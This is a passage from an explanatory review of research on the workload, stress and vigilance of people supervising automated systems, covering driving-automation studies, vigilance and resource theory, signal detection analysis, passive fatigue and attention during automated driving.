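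### The 2014 review of driving studies

De Winter and colleagues reviewed 37 studies with 1,049 participants, almost all in driving simulators. In 32 studies, drivers rated their workload, either on the NASA-TLX or on a single scale of mental effort. In 12, they completed as many small tasks as they could on an in-car display. The review compared manual driving with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead while the driver steers, and with systems that control both speed and steering.

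| Average across studies | Manual | Adaptive cruise control | Speed and steering automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
| Display tasks completed (manual = 100) | 100 | 112 | 261 |

The three-second rule explains this pattern well. With adaptive cruise control, drivers still steer, so they have to keep looking back at the road and the relief is small. Automating the steering as well removes that constraint. Stapel and colleagues give the resulting drop in workload as 21%, meaning 21 points on the 100-point scale, which is nearly half the rating for manual driving.

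Drivers rated their workload lower with automated speed and steering than with manual driving in all 15 comparisons, and the editorial *Driving Automation and Autonomy* calls the effect very robust. That description fits the direction of the effect but not its size. Six of the comparisons come from Young and Stanton, whose drivers also had to compare figures on a display. In the review's data, the average rating fell from 61 to 15 in those six comparisons and from 38 to 28 in the other nine. The reduction may be largest for people who are already doing two tasks.

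The review also combined systems that require supervision with systems that let the driver stop watching the road. In the six conditions where the driver had to keep supervising, Stapel and colleagues found an average drop of 13.5 points. This figure is more relevant to a car like a Tesla, but *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the findings on partial automation as mixed, with some studies reporting about the same workload as in manual driving.

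Drivers completed 2.6 times as many display tasks with speed and steering automated, but this mostly measures how freely they could look away from the road. Performance on tasks that didn't require looking at anything did not differ significantly between manual and automated driving. In one simulator study, for example, 49 drivers played Twenty Questions about equally well either way. There were only a few such studies, so they could have missed a small benefit. Still, automation appears to reduce visual demands much more than mental ones, and a driver supervising it is supposed to keep watching the road.

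A supervisor can, however, use the freed capacity to watch the road better. In a real military convoy, 12 drivers looking for barrels, cones and trash cans along the way found 47 percent of them with automation and 39 percent when driving manually. In another convoy experiment, drivers took an average of 5.75 seconds to spot silhouettes beside the road with automation, compared with 7.45 seconds without it. These results support the version of the relief view in which handing over control makes people more aware of their surroundings.

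The convoy drivers had instructions to search, though, and drivers without such instructions often did something else. In a simulator with a DVD player, people watched DVDs 32.5 percent of the time under automation and 2.6 percent of the time when driving by hand. De Winter and colleagues concluded that drivers' awareness improves if they are motivated or told to look for things, and gets worse if they take up tasks unrelated to driving.

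Heart rate data add little support to this view. In one of the larger simulator studies, heart rate averaged 82.3 beats per minute in manual driving and 75.6 with automation, but everyone drove manually first, and heart rate tends to fall as people get used to an experiment. Partly for this reason, De Winter and colleagues considered the heart rate evidence weak.

### Low load on a real motorway

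Supervising an automated car in real traffic can feel like light work. Nine Tesla drivers studied by Heikoop and colleagues gave an average TLX workload score of 19 out of 100 over 64 minutes on Autopilot, with 21 in the first half and 16 in the second. That average is not far above the scores of people who were only waiting. In one of the two drives, the drivers also had to press a button each time they went under a bridge. They did so for 88 percent of the bridges, and their average workload score was 19 with this task and 18 without it, which suggests that they had spare capacity.

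The nine drivers' average heart rate fell from 71.1 beats per minute in the first drive to 66.4 in the second, with eight of them showing a decrease. Distress, measured with the Dundee questionnaire, was slightly above its starting level after the first drive and slightly below it after the second. Heikoop and colleagues interpret the changes as drivers getting used to the car and the experiment.

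But nobody in the study drove the route by hand, so it shows that the load was low, not that Autopilot reduced it. Motorway driving may have been easy for these people anyway. Earlier road studies found that heart rate also falls over time in manual driving, so Autopilot may not have contributed to the decline. The nine drivers worked for a car company, had extra driver training and were used to fast cars. They followed a lead car, which spared them some decisions, and a professional safety driver sat beside them. An ordinary owner driving alone could easily find the same hour more demanding.

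### Does more automation mean less work?

Most driving studies compare one or two systems with manual control, so they reveal little about whether workload keeps falling as a machine takes on more. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey examined this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments from fields such as process control and aviation. They treated a system as more automated if it did more of the work within one of Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions, or if it also helped with a later function, such as deciding as well as analyzing information.

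Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by results, and they counted differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated a correlation called Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of systems. If there are no ties, the formula is:

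tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose that three systems, from least to most automated, receive workload ratings of 60, 40 and 50. Workload falls from the first system to the second and from the first to the third, but rises from the second to the third. One pair is in the same order as the degree of automation and two are in the opposite order, so tau is (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33. A tau of −1 would mean that workload fell at every step.

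| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation works | 8 | 0.29 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |

All five averages are in the direction the researchers expected, but the one for workload is the least certain. Its p-value was 0.056, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, even with a one-tailed test, which makes the cutoff easier to reach. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, showed no relationship in four and rose strongly in two. The second-task result is no more certain, since only three of the eight experiments found any benefit. Tau measures how consistently a result moves in one direction, not how far, so −0.24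 doesn't mean that workload fell by 24 percent.

The last two rows show the drawbacks that accompany these benefits. The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments that compared a system that only helped people understand a situation with one that also helped choose or carry out the response. Tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, although the second figure rests on at most six experiments. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of what is going on. If so, making fewer decisions both relieves people and makes it harder for them to take over, so a designer can't simply keep the relief and remove the difficulty.

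It's uncertain how far these results apply outside the laboratory. Most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 experiments, doubt that experimental data can predict performance in reasonably complex systems, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree. This objection applies as much to the evidence for automation's drawbacks as to the evidence for its benefits.

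### Supervising a robot swarm

Planning tests this view better than steering does, because it takes far more thought. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, built a system that helps an operator direct a large group of robots during a simulated emergency at a chemical plant. Flying, walking and wheeled robots look for fires, leaks and injured people. Formal rules fix the order in which the robots may do things, a language model proposes the steps for each task, and a scheduler assigns the steps to robots. The operator checks and corrects the proposals, and helps when a plan fails.

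Eighteen volunteers, three of them with relevant expertise, planned both by hand and with the system. The system cut their interventions by 77 percent. Non-experts took an average of 48 seconds to make a plan instead of 101, and the average plan quality score rose from 7.9 to 9.0. Workload ratings on the NASA-TLX fell by 49 percent. In a smaller trial with eight real robots in a model plant, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 3.3.

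The size of the reduction in stress is less clear. The paper's abstract describes the 49 percent as a drop in physiological stress, but the results section attributes it to the TLX ratings. The same section reports much smaller reductions from the bodily measures, about 11 percent for both workload and stress. The smaller figure is the better estimate of the volunteers' physical response. Heart rate and sweating rose together when the robots couldn't find what a plan required and the operator had to look for an alternative, so the remaining stress was concentrated in those moments.

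The manual baseline was also very demanding, and hardly anyone would choose to plan for dozens of robots by hand. Automation can make that job manageable but still leave the operator with a lot to do. In an 11-minute demonstration with 40 robots, a single operator performed 140 interface operations, about one every five seconds. If automation frees some of an operator's time, an employer could assign that person more robots, which might leave them as busy as before.

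### Self-report, short drives and first-time users

Much of the evidence that automation lightens the load comes from people's own ratings. Reduced physical demand explains only part of the drop in these ratings. Three of the comparisons in de Winter and colleagues' review used the single effort scale, which has no separate question about physical demand, and the average rating still fell from 29 to 17. Ratings are the right evidence for how work feels, because TLX scores closely track distress. But a low score is much weaker evidence that a person had attention to spare. On-road comparisons, including Stapel and colleagues' own, have found slower responses under automation despite lower ratings.

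The drives were also short, averaging one hour in the 2014 review, including training, and never lasting more than three. Short drives can lead researchers to underestimate the relief from automation as well as overestimate it. In a simulator study by Saxby and colleagues, workload ratings were the same for manual and automated driving after 10 minutes. After 50 minutes they were considerably lower with automation, because manual driving had become more taxing and automated driving had not. Automation may affect drivers differently if they must stay alert for several hours, since long vigilance tasks can themselves be stressful and frustrating.

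A road test that Banks and Stanton published in 2016 fits least well with the view that handing over tasks lightens the load. Drivers rated their workload at 42 with a prototype automated system and 27 when driving by hand. The automated part lasted only nine minutes, and Banks and Stanton thought the high ratings might simply reflect first-time use.

Inexperience probably isn't the whole explanation, because Heikoop and colleagues' drivers were also new to their system and gave it an average rating of 19. But those drivers were unusually skilled and had practiced on a test track first. Banks and Stanton's drivers had no training with the prototype, which suggested when to overtake and left them to decide whether to follow the advice. They also had to carry out three maneuvers and answer interview questions, and reported problems with how the car behaved. Any of these could have raised the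 ratings. The result is good evidence that automation can take over the steering and still leave a driver with more to do, but weak evidence that supervision is hard in general.

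## The view that supervising a machine is hard and stressful

Broader evidence that supervision is hard comes from research on vigilance, which began in the Second World War. British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more signals as a flight went on, even though they were extensively trained and motivated. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the Royal Air Force asked for help, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth recreated the problem with a simulated radar display. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

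For a long time, researchers usually explained this decline by saying that watching a screen takes so little effort that people become understimulated and miss signals. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argued almost the opposite, that vigilance "requires hard mental work and is stressful". They thought this applied to most systems that people monitor, particularly those with automated parts.

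### The argument from limited attention

Their explanation, known as resource theory, goes roughly like this:

1. Rare signals arrive without warning, so the observer has to inspect every event, including the many that turn out to be nothing.
2. Each inspection draws on a limited supply of attentional resources.
3. The watch leaves no time for the supply to recover, so it shrinks.
4. With less attention available, the observer gets worse at telling signals from other events, and detection declines.
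5. People feel stressed when a task demands more than they think they can give, so the continuous effort produces distress.

Helton and Russell (2015) specify that "resources" in this theory means particular executive processing resources, not willpower in general. Nobody can observe these resources directly, so if missed signals were the only evidence that resources had run low, using low resources to explain the missed signals would be circular. Warm and colleagues therefore relied on four kinds of evidence: comparisons of different tasks, workload ratings, blood flow in the brain, and stress questionnaires.

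### Four lines of evidence

If monitoring uses up attention, more demanding monitoring tasks should be harder to sustain. Researchers can test this by varying whether the observer has to remember anything. In a comparison task, two lines appear together and the observer reports when one is longer than the other. In a memory task, both lines are sometimes longer than usual, so the observer has to compare them with a remembered standard. *Task Engagement and Attentional Resources* (Matthews, Warm and Smith, 2017) cites a 1995 meta-analysis in which memory tasks with fast-paced events were especially prone to large declines in performance.

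Their own results were less clear. They gave 229 students both kinds of task for 12 minutes each, with one pair of lines per second. The students caught fewer targets in the memory task. Detection declined in both tasks, but not significantly faster in the memory task. So the extra demand made the task harder but did not clearly use up attention sooner.

The effect of display speed may be better evidence that monitoring is hard. The National Academies' review reports that people catch fewer signals when irrelevant events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. People also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, which stops them from resting in between. Both results make sense if the effort comes from inspecting the irrelevant events.

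The second kind of evidence is people's own workload ratings. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, asked 64 students to act as quality inspectors for 50 minutes. Every three seconds, they saw an image of a part for a fifth of a second, and one part in 20 was damaged. Half the students pressed a key for damaged parts, while the other half pressed it for every good part, a routine that supporters of a rival theory had designed to make people mindless. Both groups' average workload ratings on the NASA-TLX were toward the upper end of the scale, far above those of people who had sorted playing cards.

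But the card sorters worked for only four minutes. The comparison shows that the questionnaire can detect easy work, but not how 50 minutes of easy work would feel. TLX scores also correlate closely with distress, so the evidence on workload and the evidence on stress shouldn't count as fully independent.

Measuring blood flow avoids the circularity because it doesn't depend on ratings or missed signals. *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) describes experiments that used ultrasound to track blood flow on each side of the brain. Mental work produces carbon dioxide, which widens the blood vessels and increases the flow, so the researchers treated the speed of the flow as a sign of how much processing the brain was doing.

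In the first experiment, people watched pairs of lines for 30 minutes, and their detections and blood flow both fell over that time. Blood flow stayed level in a control group that looked at the same lines for just as long without having to detect anything, so sitting in front of a screen doesn't explain the fall. Blood flow was higher overall in the memory task than in the comparison task.

A later experiment tested whether attention runs down because people have to watch continuously. People watched a simulated air traffic display for 40 minutes, looking for planes on a collision course. Some of them heard the word "look" shortly before a collision course was due to appear, which let them rest at other times. Detection held steady when these cues were perfectly reliable, but it declined when they were 80 or 40 percent reliable and when there were none. Blood flow in the brain followed the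 same pattern, but only on the right side and only when the planes were faint. This suggests that supervisors still have to keep watching if a warning is right only most of the time.

It's still unclear whether falling blood flow means that attention has run out. People who gradually stop trying would also do less processing, which could lower blood flow too, and ultrasound can't distinguish the two causes. The control group doesn't settle this, because people without a task have no effort to withdraw. In a 12-minute task with letters that flashed for 40 milliseconds, detection declined while blood flow and blood oxygen stayed level. Warm and colleagues suggest that 12 minutes may be too short for blood flow to fall. If they're right, detection can decline before the main physical sign of depletion appears.

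Finally, people report more stress after keeping watch. Grier and colleagues' inspectors were more distressed and less engaged afterward than both the card sorters and the questionnaire's reference group. They also had more intrusive thoughts about how well they were doing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were working mindlessly. In the 2017 experiment, distress rose by 0.56 standard deviations after the two 12-minute tasks, while engagement fell by 1.08.

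Engagement changed about twice as much as distress, but the underload view also predicts that people become disengaged, so only the rise in distress favors the strain view over it. Matthews and colleagues treat engagement as a marker of available attention, with some support. In their second study, 96 of 204 people came back for testing with a common cold, which lowered both their engagement and their detection rate. In a statistical model, the loss of engagement explained the cold's whole effect on detection, but this was not true of its effect on simple reaction times. Warm and colleagues also report that engagement and blood flow, measured during a short set of tests, together predicted later vigilance with a correlation of 0.36. This may be useful for selecting operators, but it leaves about 87 percent of the variation unexplained.

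### Sensitivity and caution

A falling detection rate doesn't prove that people have become worse at recognizing signals, because they may only have become more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence, that signals give more on average, and that the observer responds when the evidence passes a cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from signals and from other events, in standard deviations:

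d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of signals the observer reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of other events the observer wrongly reports as signals. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. Suppose an inspector's hit rate falls from 90% to 70% during a watch.

| | Hits | False alarms | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d′ |
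|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 90% | 5% | 1.28 | −1.64 | 2.9 |
| End, if false alarms stay the same | 70% | 5% | 0.52 | −1.64 | 2.2 |
| End, if false alarms also fall | 70% | 0.8% | 0.52 | −2.41 | 2.9 |

A ten-minute block of Grier and colleagues' watch contained 10 damaged parts and 190 good ones. At these rates, the inspector would catch nine damaged parts in the first block and seven in the last. If they still wrongly rejected nine or ten good parts in the last block, they would have become worse at telling good parts from damaged ones. If they wrongly rejected only one or two, they could tell the parts apart as well as before, but would want more evidence before rejecting one.

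Resource theory predicts that sensitivity will fall, and fall further in more demanding tasks. The theory isn't needed to explain growing caution, because someone who expects many signals and then encounters very few has good reason to become more cautious, however much attention they have left.

The evidence is mixed on whether people lose sensitivity to signals or only become more cautious about reporting them. According to the National Academies review, many studies found only growing caution, and true losses of sensitivity seemed to be restricted to extremely demanding tasks, with faint signals, fast events or a memory load. The 1995 meta-analysis found that such losses were more common than earlier work had suggested. In Grier and colleagues' standard task, false alarms averaged 3 percent and did not change significantly as hits fell, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. But 3 percent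 is only about six false alarms per block, so a modest fall would be hard to detect. The 2017 line tasks produced too few false alarms for this kind of analysis.

### Hazard detection in automated cars

Several experiments have looked for the same decline in people supervising a car. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), people sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards. Their detection rate fell steeply, their reactions slowed, and they rated the job as demanding and distressing.

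The same researchers ran a follow-up with 60 licensed drivers, described in Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). The drivers had to spot vehicles that were intruding into their lane or had stopped dangerously at an intersection, and ignore those that had stopped safely. Accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent over 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes, drivers caught at most about 88 percent of the hazards.

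The follow-up also varied how hard the monitoring was. As Mishler and Chen explain in *Boring but Demanding*, drivers did worse when vehicles came more often and when it was harder to predict where a hazard would appear. This is what resource theory predicts. DeLucia also offered a different explanation for the decline: people get used to the car doing the driving and become complacent. If so, they may miss hazards because they trust the car, not because watching it has worn them out.

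Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024), in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, found that vigilance declined more steeply in automated driving than in manual driving. The comparison matters because drivers also lose vigilance when they steer by hand on monotonous roads, so a decline measured only during automated driving might have nothing to do with automation.

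Mishler and Chen ran an experiment in which 117 people watched a 45-minute video of a partially automated drive and pressed the space bar whenever an oncoming vehicle crossed the centerline. A vehicle passed about every two seconds, and 68 of the 1,350 were hazards. The hit rate fell from 98.7 percent in the first quarter to 93.8 percent in the last, and the average response slowed from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds. False alarms did not change significantly. The average hit and false alarm rates give a d′ of about 4.2 at the start and 3.6 at the end, so people seem to have become worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones. Distress rose by 0.44 standard deviations and engagement fell by 0.73.

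The researchers also report growing caution and take it as a sign of disengagement. This inference seems weak because their measure of caution rises automatically when hits fall and false alarms stay the same. For the inspector in the worked example, the measure would rise from 0.36 to 0.78 with no change in false alarms.

Another of Mishler and Chen's results is harder for resource theory to explain. One group heard eight easy general-knowledge questions during the drive, such as whether January is the first month of the year. They caught 98.0 percent of the hazards, compared with 94.5 percent for a group that heard no questions. If watching the road drained a limited supply of attention, extra work should not have helped. A third group answered questions about the road itself, such as whether the speed limit was 55, and did no better than the group without questions. Mishler and Chen think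 these questions canceled out the benefit by competing with the hazards for visual attention. They also think depletion and disengagement both contribute to the decline. Eight short questions are a very small load, so the result rules out a simple version of resource theory but not the whole theory.

### Stress hormones and control rooms

If long watches are stressful, the stress should probably show in levels of adrenaline and noradrenaline, two hormones that prepare the body for action. In *Boredom and Monotony as a Consequence of Automation*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Thackray (1980) found that the evidence gave the strain view little support.

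In the most cited study, people spent three hours doing a complex task, three hours doing a simple monitoring task and three hours reading magazines. Average hormone levels were generally higher during both tasks than during the reading. But Thackray pointed out that they rose markedly only during the complex task. During monitoring, they either fell throughout or fell and then rose slightly, and noradrenaline was already higher before monitoring began than it was in the reading session. Two similar studies measured hormones almost continuously through catheters. Adrenaline rose at the start of monitoring, apparently in anticipation, and had returned to control levels by the end of the session, which lasted one hour in one study and three in the other.

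Thackray concluded that monotony is not stressful in itself but could be when combined with a need to stay highly alert. His example was an air traffic controller who doesn't trust an automated system enough to relax. The review did not test this idea, but the idea fits the supervisor of an unreliable machine quite well. The laboratory watches also required people to stay alert, so the important difference may be that nothing bad happened when they missed a signal.

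The few hormone studies of people at work don't help the strain view much either. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* describes a study of power plant technicians with high workloads, but their cortisol levels didn't correlate with their TLX ratings. Since cortisol responds mainly to social threat, this doesn't show that the job was relaxing. In *The influence of production systems on physiological responses*, sixteen women sorted wooden slats on three production systems. Their adrenaline and noradrenaline levels were 14 percent lower on the most automated one. This favors the relief view, but the women were still making rapid sorting decisions, not just monitoring a machine, and the automation may have saved them physical effort.

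Fallahi, Motamedzade and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of operators' mental workload using physiological and subjective measures*, recorded heart and brain activity, but not hormones, in 40 men who monitored cement production, city traffic or a power plant. The men's workload scores on the TLX averaged 52 in quiet periods and 63 in busy ones. Even the quiet-period average is above the 42 that Babaei and colleagues cite as the average for studies in general, so routine monitoring may be harder than it looks.

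This figure may be too high. The operators' highest rating in quiet periods was for performance, which the researchers took to mean that the operators were doing well. But a high performance rating on the TLX normally means poor performance, so if the operators used the scale the other way round, their total scores were too high. Average heart rate rose from 76 beats per minute at rest to 80 in busy periods, but it was also 80 during the rest at the end of the shift. The more reliable result is that workload rose when operators had more to do, which doesn't show that quiet monitoring is a strain.

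### Are laboratory watches a fair comparison?

Laboratory vigilance tasks are duller than most real supervision, and their signals are fainter. Participants in Grier and colleagues' study sat alone in a soundproof chamber, without watches or phones, looking for a dot half a centimeter out of place. A car drifting across the centerline is large, stays in view for longer and obviously matters. Cabrall et al. (2016) compared published experiments on driving vigilance with the tasks that produced the classic vigilance decrement and found little overlap.

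The National Academies' review further supports this objection. People catch more signals when each one lasts longer, up to about four seconds. In several experiments where people watched 6 to 36 signal sources, detection declined little or not at all over several hours. People also showed no decline on tasks they had practiced until their responses became automatic. For an experienced driver, noticing brake lights is probably more like these practiced tasks than like a student's search for a misplaced dot.

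The best reply is that the problem first appeared outside the laboratory, among trained crews hunting real submarines, and that it also appears in simulated cars where the hazards are other vehicles. Even people watching the complex displays missed many signals throughout, so a varied scene may keep performance from declining without making people good supervisors.

Real hazards are also much rarer than simulated ones. Mishler and Chen showed about three every two minutes, while the Tesla drivers in Heikoop and colleagues' road study overrode the automation about once every 45 minutes. People catch fewer signals when signals are rarer, so simulators may make supervision look easier than it is. But they may make it look harder, because a real driver doesn't usually have to judge a possible hazard every two seconds, and a fast stream of events is one of the strongest known causes of declining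 vigilance. It's unclear which effect matters more. Road experiments could help, but the usual detection task had not yet proved accurate for tracking vigilance in partially automated cars on real roads, according to Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*.

The reply is more convincing about missed hazards than about stress. The drivers in Heikoop and colleagues' study reported a low workload when supervising a real car, and their distress hardly changed. Even allowing for their skill and the easy route, the contrast with laboratory findings is large. The strain plausibly comes from judging one ambiguous event after another, and not just from being responsible for a machine. If so, supervision should be most stressful when the machine makes frequent mistakes that closely resemble its normal behavior.

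## The view that supervision leaves people underloaded and disengaged

A machine that rarely makes mistakes leaves its supervisor with very little to judge. In the underload view, this is the main problem, because people with too little to do become tired or inattentive and then react slowly when they have to intervene. Researchers have proposed three mechanisms, and the right remedy depends on which one is responsible. Shorter shifts should help if fatigue builds up over a drive, but they would help much less if a person's capacity for attention shrinks within minutes. If a driver's mind has wandered, the driver may be wide awake and need only a reminder.

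### Passive fatigue

Desmond and Hancock (2001), in *Active and Passive Fatigue States*, distinguished two kinds of fatigue. Active fatigue comes from making continuous adjustments for a long time, as when steering through heavy traffic. Passive fatigue comes from monitoring a system that rarely or never requires a movement. Desmond and Hancock thought passive fatigue developed over several hours of "doing what appears to be nothing at all", and they expected automation to replace drivers' active fatigue with it.

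Saxby, Matthews and colleagues tested the distinction in two experiments in *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving*. In the first, 108 students drove a simulator for 10, 30 or 50 minutes. One group had to correct for frequent gusts of wind, another drove normally, and a third sat in a fully automated car. The third group only had to press the turn signal if one of two red diamonds on the screen changed into an arrow to indicate that the automation had failed, which never happened.

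On the Dundee questionnaire, all three groups were less engaged after the drive, but engagement fell most in the automated group. Leaving aside stable differences between people, the change from before to after the drive accounted for 74 percent of the variation in engagement in that group, compared with 32 percent for normal driving and 14 percent for driving in wind. Distress rose most in the wind, and the automated group ended up no more distressed than the normal drivers.

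The drivers using automation passed the same schools, farms and pedestrians as everyone else, so a dull view doesn't explain their loss of engagement. *Do road users get tired sooner when workload is low?*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, likewise attributes passive fatigue to having too little to do rather than too little to see.

The second experiment tested whether this state affects safety. Saxby and colleagues assigned 168 students to the same three conditions for 10 or 30 minutes. They then switched off the wind and the automation and had everyone drive by hand for four minutes. About two and a half minutes into this stretch, a parked van pulled out in front of the car.

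Students who had been in the automated car took an average of 1.38 seconds to brake, compared with 1.22 seconds after normal driving and 1.16 after driving in wind. At 100 kilometers per hour, braking 0.16 seconds later than after normal driving adds about 4.4 meters to the stopping distance. The automated-car group also took longer to swerve than the wind group, at 1.02 seconds compared with 0.65. Most of the students hit the van, including all 28 who had spent 30 minutes in the automated car.

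The automated group had practiced less in the simulator than the others, which could have slowed their braking. But they kept to their lane more steadily than the wind group, so poor steering skill probably wasn't the main reason. Passive fatigue is a plausible cause, but there is a bigger gap in the evidence for it, because the automated group's engagement scores on the questionnaire were not significantly lower than the normal drivers' in this experiment.

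These experiments suggest that people can disengage much sooner than Desmond and Hancock thought. In *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, performance on the detection response task began to decline only after 40 minutes of automated driving, but that isn't a safe limit for drivers who don't have a button-pressing task to do.

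### Shrinking attentional capacity

Most theories of workload treat attentional capacity as roughly fixed, so an easier task leaves more of it to spare. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton proposed malleable attentional resources theory, which holds that capacity itself shrinks when a task demands less. When automation takes over the steering, for example, the driver's capacity shrinks to fit the easier job. If the automation then fails, demand jumps, and the driver has less attention available than someone who was steering all along. As a result, the driver may be overloaded by an emergency that the other person could handle.

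To test the theory, they had people drive a simulator at four levels of automation and compare figures on an in-car display whenever they had time. To allow for the extra time that automation gives drivers to look at the display, they tracked the drivers' eyes and calculated a measure that works roughly like this:

attention ratio = correct answers / time spent looking at the display

Young and Stanton found that drivers needed to look for longer per correct answer as automation increased, and interpreted this as a loss of capacity. To use invented numbers, suppose that a driver gives 20 correct answers in 40 seconds of looking while steering by hand, and 60 in 200 seconds with automation. The driver's rate falls from 0.5 to 0.3 correct answers per second of looking, even though the total triples, which looks like a large gain in spare capacity.

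The ratio could also fall because drivers in an automated car can take their time, while someone who is steering has to work out the answer quickly and look back at the road. Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, point out that underloaded people might use less attention because their capacity has shrunk or because they are making less effort. Offering a reward for quick answers could help distinguish these explanations, since drivers who had only been making less effort should be able to speed up at once.

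*A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* raises a more basic objection, criticizing the idea of mental resources as a metaphor that lumps together attention, memory and effort and is hard to measure. This seems especially damaging to Young and Stanton's theory, because if nobody can measure the supply of attention separately from its use, a smaller supply looks the same as a normal supply that the driver isn't fully using.

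Solís-Marcos and colleagues looked for signs of underload in the brain's response to sounds. Twenty people drove a simulator six times for about five minutes each, three times by hand and three times with partial automation. They knew the automation was not fully reliable and that they had to monitor it. Throughout each drive, they pressed a button whenever they heard a high tone among low ones. The researchers used EEG to measure the P3, a peak in brain activity roughly 250 to 400 milliseconds after a tone that tends to be larger when people give the tone more attention.

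With the automation on, drivers rated the task as less mentally demanding, and their P3 was smaller. If capacity were fixed and drivers used all of it, easier driving should have left more attention for the tones and made the P3 larger. The result is good evidence that attention can drop within minutes, before long-term fatigue can develop, but it doesn't show whether capacity or effort had fallen.

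### Mind-wandering

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes theories in which monotony bores people, who then turn their attention to their own thoughts. In studies supporting this idea, people reported more off-task thinking the longer they kept watch, and they performed better when the task was more varied. People can disengage in other ways too. Drivers using automation tend to look away from the road more, and a programmer may no longer care how a coding agent reached its answer.

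*From Driver to Supervisor* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) compared manual driving with level 2 and level 3 automation in thirty people using a prototype car on a test track. Speakers played a series of beeps with occasional unexpected sounds, which the drivers were supposed to ignore. The researchers measured the P3a, a brain response that indicates how strongly an unexpected sound draws attention.

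The P3a was largest in manual driving, so drivers seem to have taken in less of their surroundings when the car was automated. NASA-TLX workload ratings were about the same for manual driving and level 2, and lower for level 3. Figalová and colleagues could not tell whether drivers had withdrawn their attention or whether supervising the car was taking it up. Supervision seems less likely to be the explanation at level 3, where workload ratings were low and drivers did not have to watch the road, but drivers at that level are free to do other things.

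Attention turned inward can weaken this brain response. Figalová and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced meditators had a smaller P3a to distracting sounds while they were meditating. But they also cite earlier driving studies that, contrary to their own result, found a smaller P3a in manual driving than in automated driving. Those studies fit the idea that automation frees attention that steering would otherwise use.

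The P3a is weak evidence about mind-wandering because it can't show what a driver was thinking about, and researchers disagree on whether automation increases or reduces it. Asking drivers at random moments whether they were thinking about the road would be a more direct test, although Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, warn that the questions themselves may prompt unrelated thoughts.

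### Underload against resource theory

Resource theory also predicts that supervisors will miss more signals over time, so a decline in performance alone doesn't show which theory is right. Changing the task is a better test. The underload predictions below apply most directly to boredom and mind-wandering.

| Change to the task | Resource theory | Underload theories |
|---|---|---|
| Signals become harder to see | Detection declines faster, because each inspection takes more attention | Detection declines more slowly, if the challenge keeps people interested |
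| People get a break | Complete rest helps most, and a different task helps only if it uses other resources | Any relief from monotony helps, including an interesting task |
| People get a second task | Detection declines faster | Detection declines more slowly, if the task keeps people alert |

The evidence on faint signals favors resource theory. Matthews and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched for a particular digit in a series. When the researchers blurred the digits, people became considerably worse at recognizing the target within 5 to 10 minutes. *Underload on the Road* nevertheless lists low demand as a factor that makes a decline more likely. Both explanations could be true, because blurring a digit makes it harder to see but no more interesting. A fairer test of the underload view would make the task more absorbing without making the signals fainter.

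Mackworth found in 1950 that amphetamine, which raises arousal, reduced the decline in vigilance, according to Matthews and colleagues. This is what one would expect if people miss signals because they are becoming drowsy. But heart rate and skin conductance, two common signs of arousal, don't reliably track how well people keep watch, so low arousal may be only part of the explanation.

Helton and Russell tested the effect of breaks on 521 students. An oval flashed on a screen every 1.2 seconds, and the students pressed a key if it was slightly farther from the center than usual. After about three and a half minutes, most switched to another activity for just under two minutes, while one group continued the task. Everyone then did the original task again. The researchers measured sensitivity with A′, which serves the same purpose as d′ but usually runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect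 performance.

| Activity during the interruption | Change in A′ | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Rest, with a countdown to the restart | +0.053 | −12 ms |
| Remembering letters | +0.024 | +4 ms |
| Watching for a rare letter | +0.004 | +25 ms |
| Remembering the positions of dots | −0.011 | +18 ms |
| Continuing the original task | −0.043 | +41 ms |

Rest was the only activity that significantly improved both measures. Helton and Russell argue that boredom can't easily explain this, because resting meant watching a countdown, which is hardly more stimulating than a memory game. In an earlier experiment with 266 students, rest also improved sensitivity, but switching to a different watching task did not.

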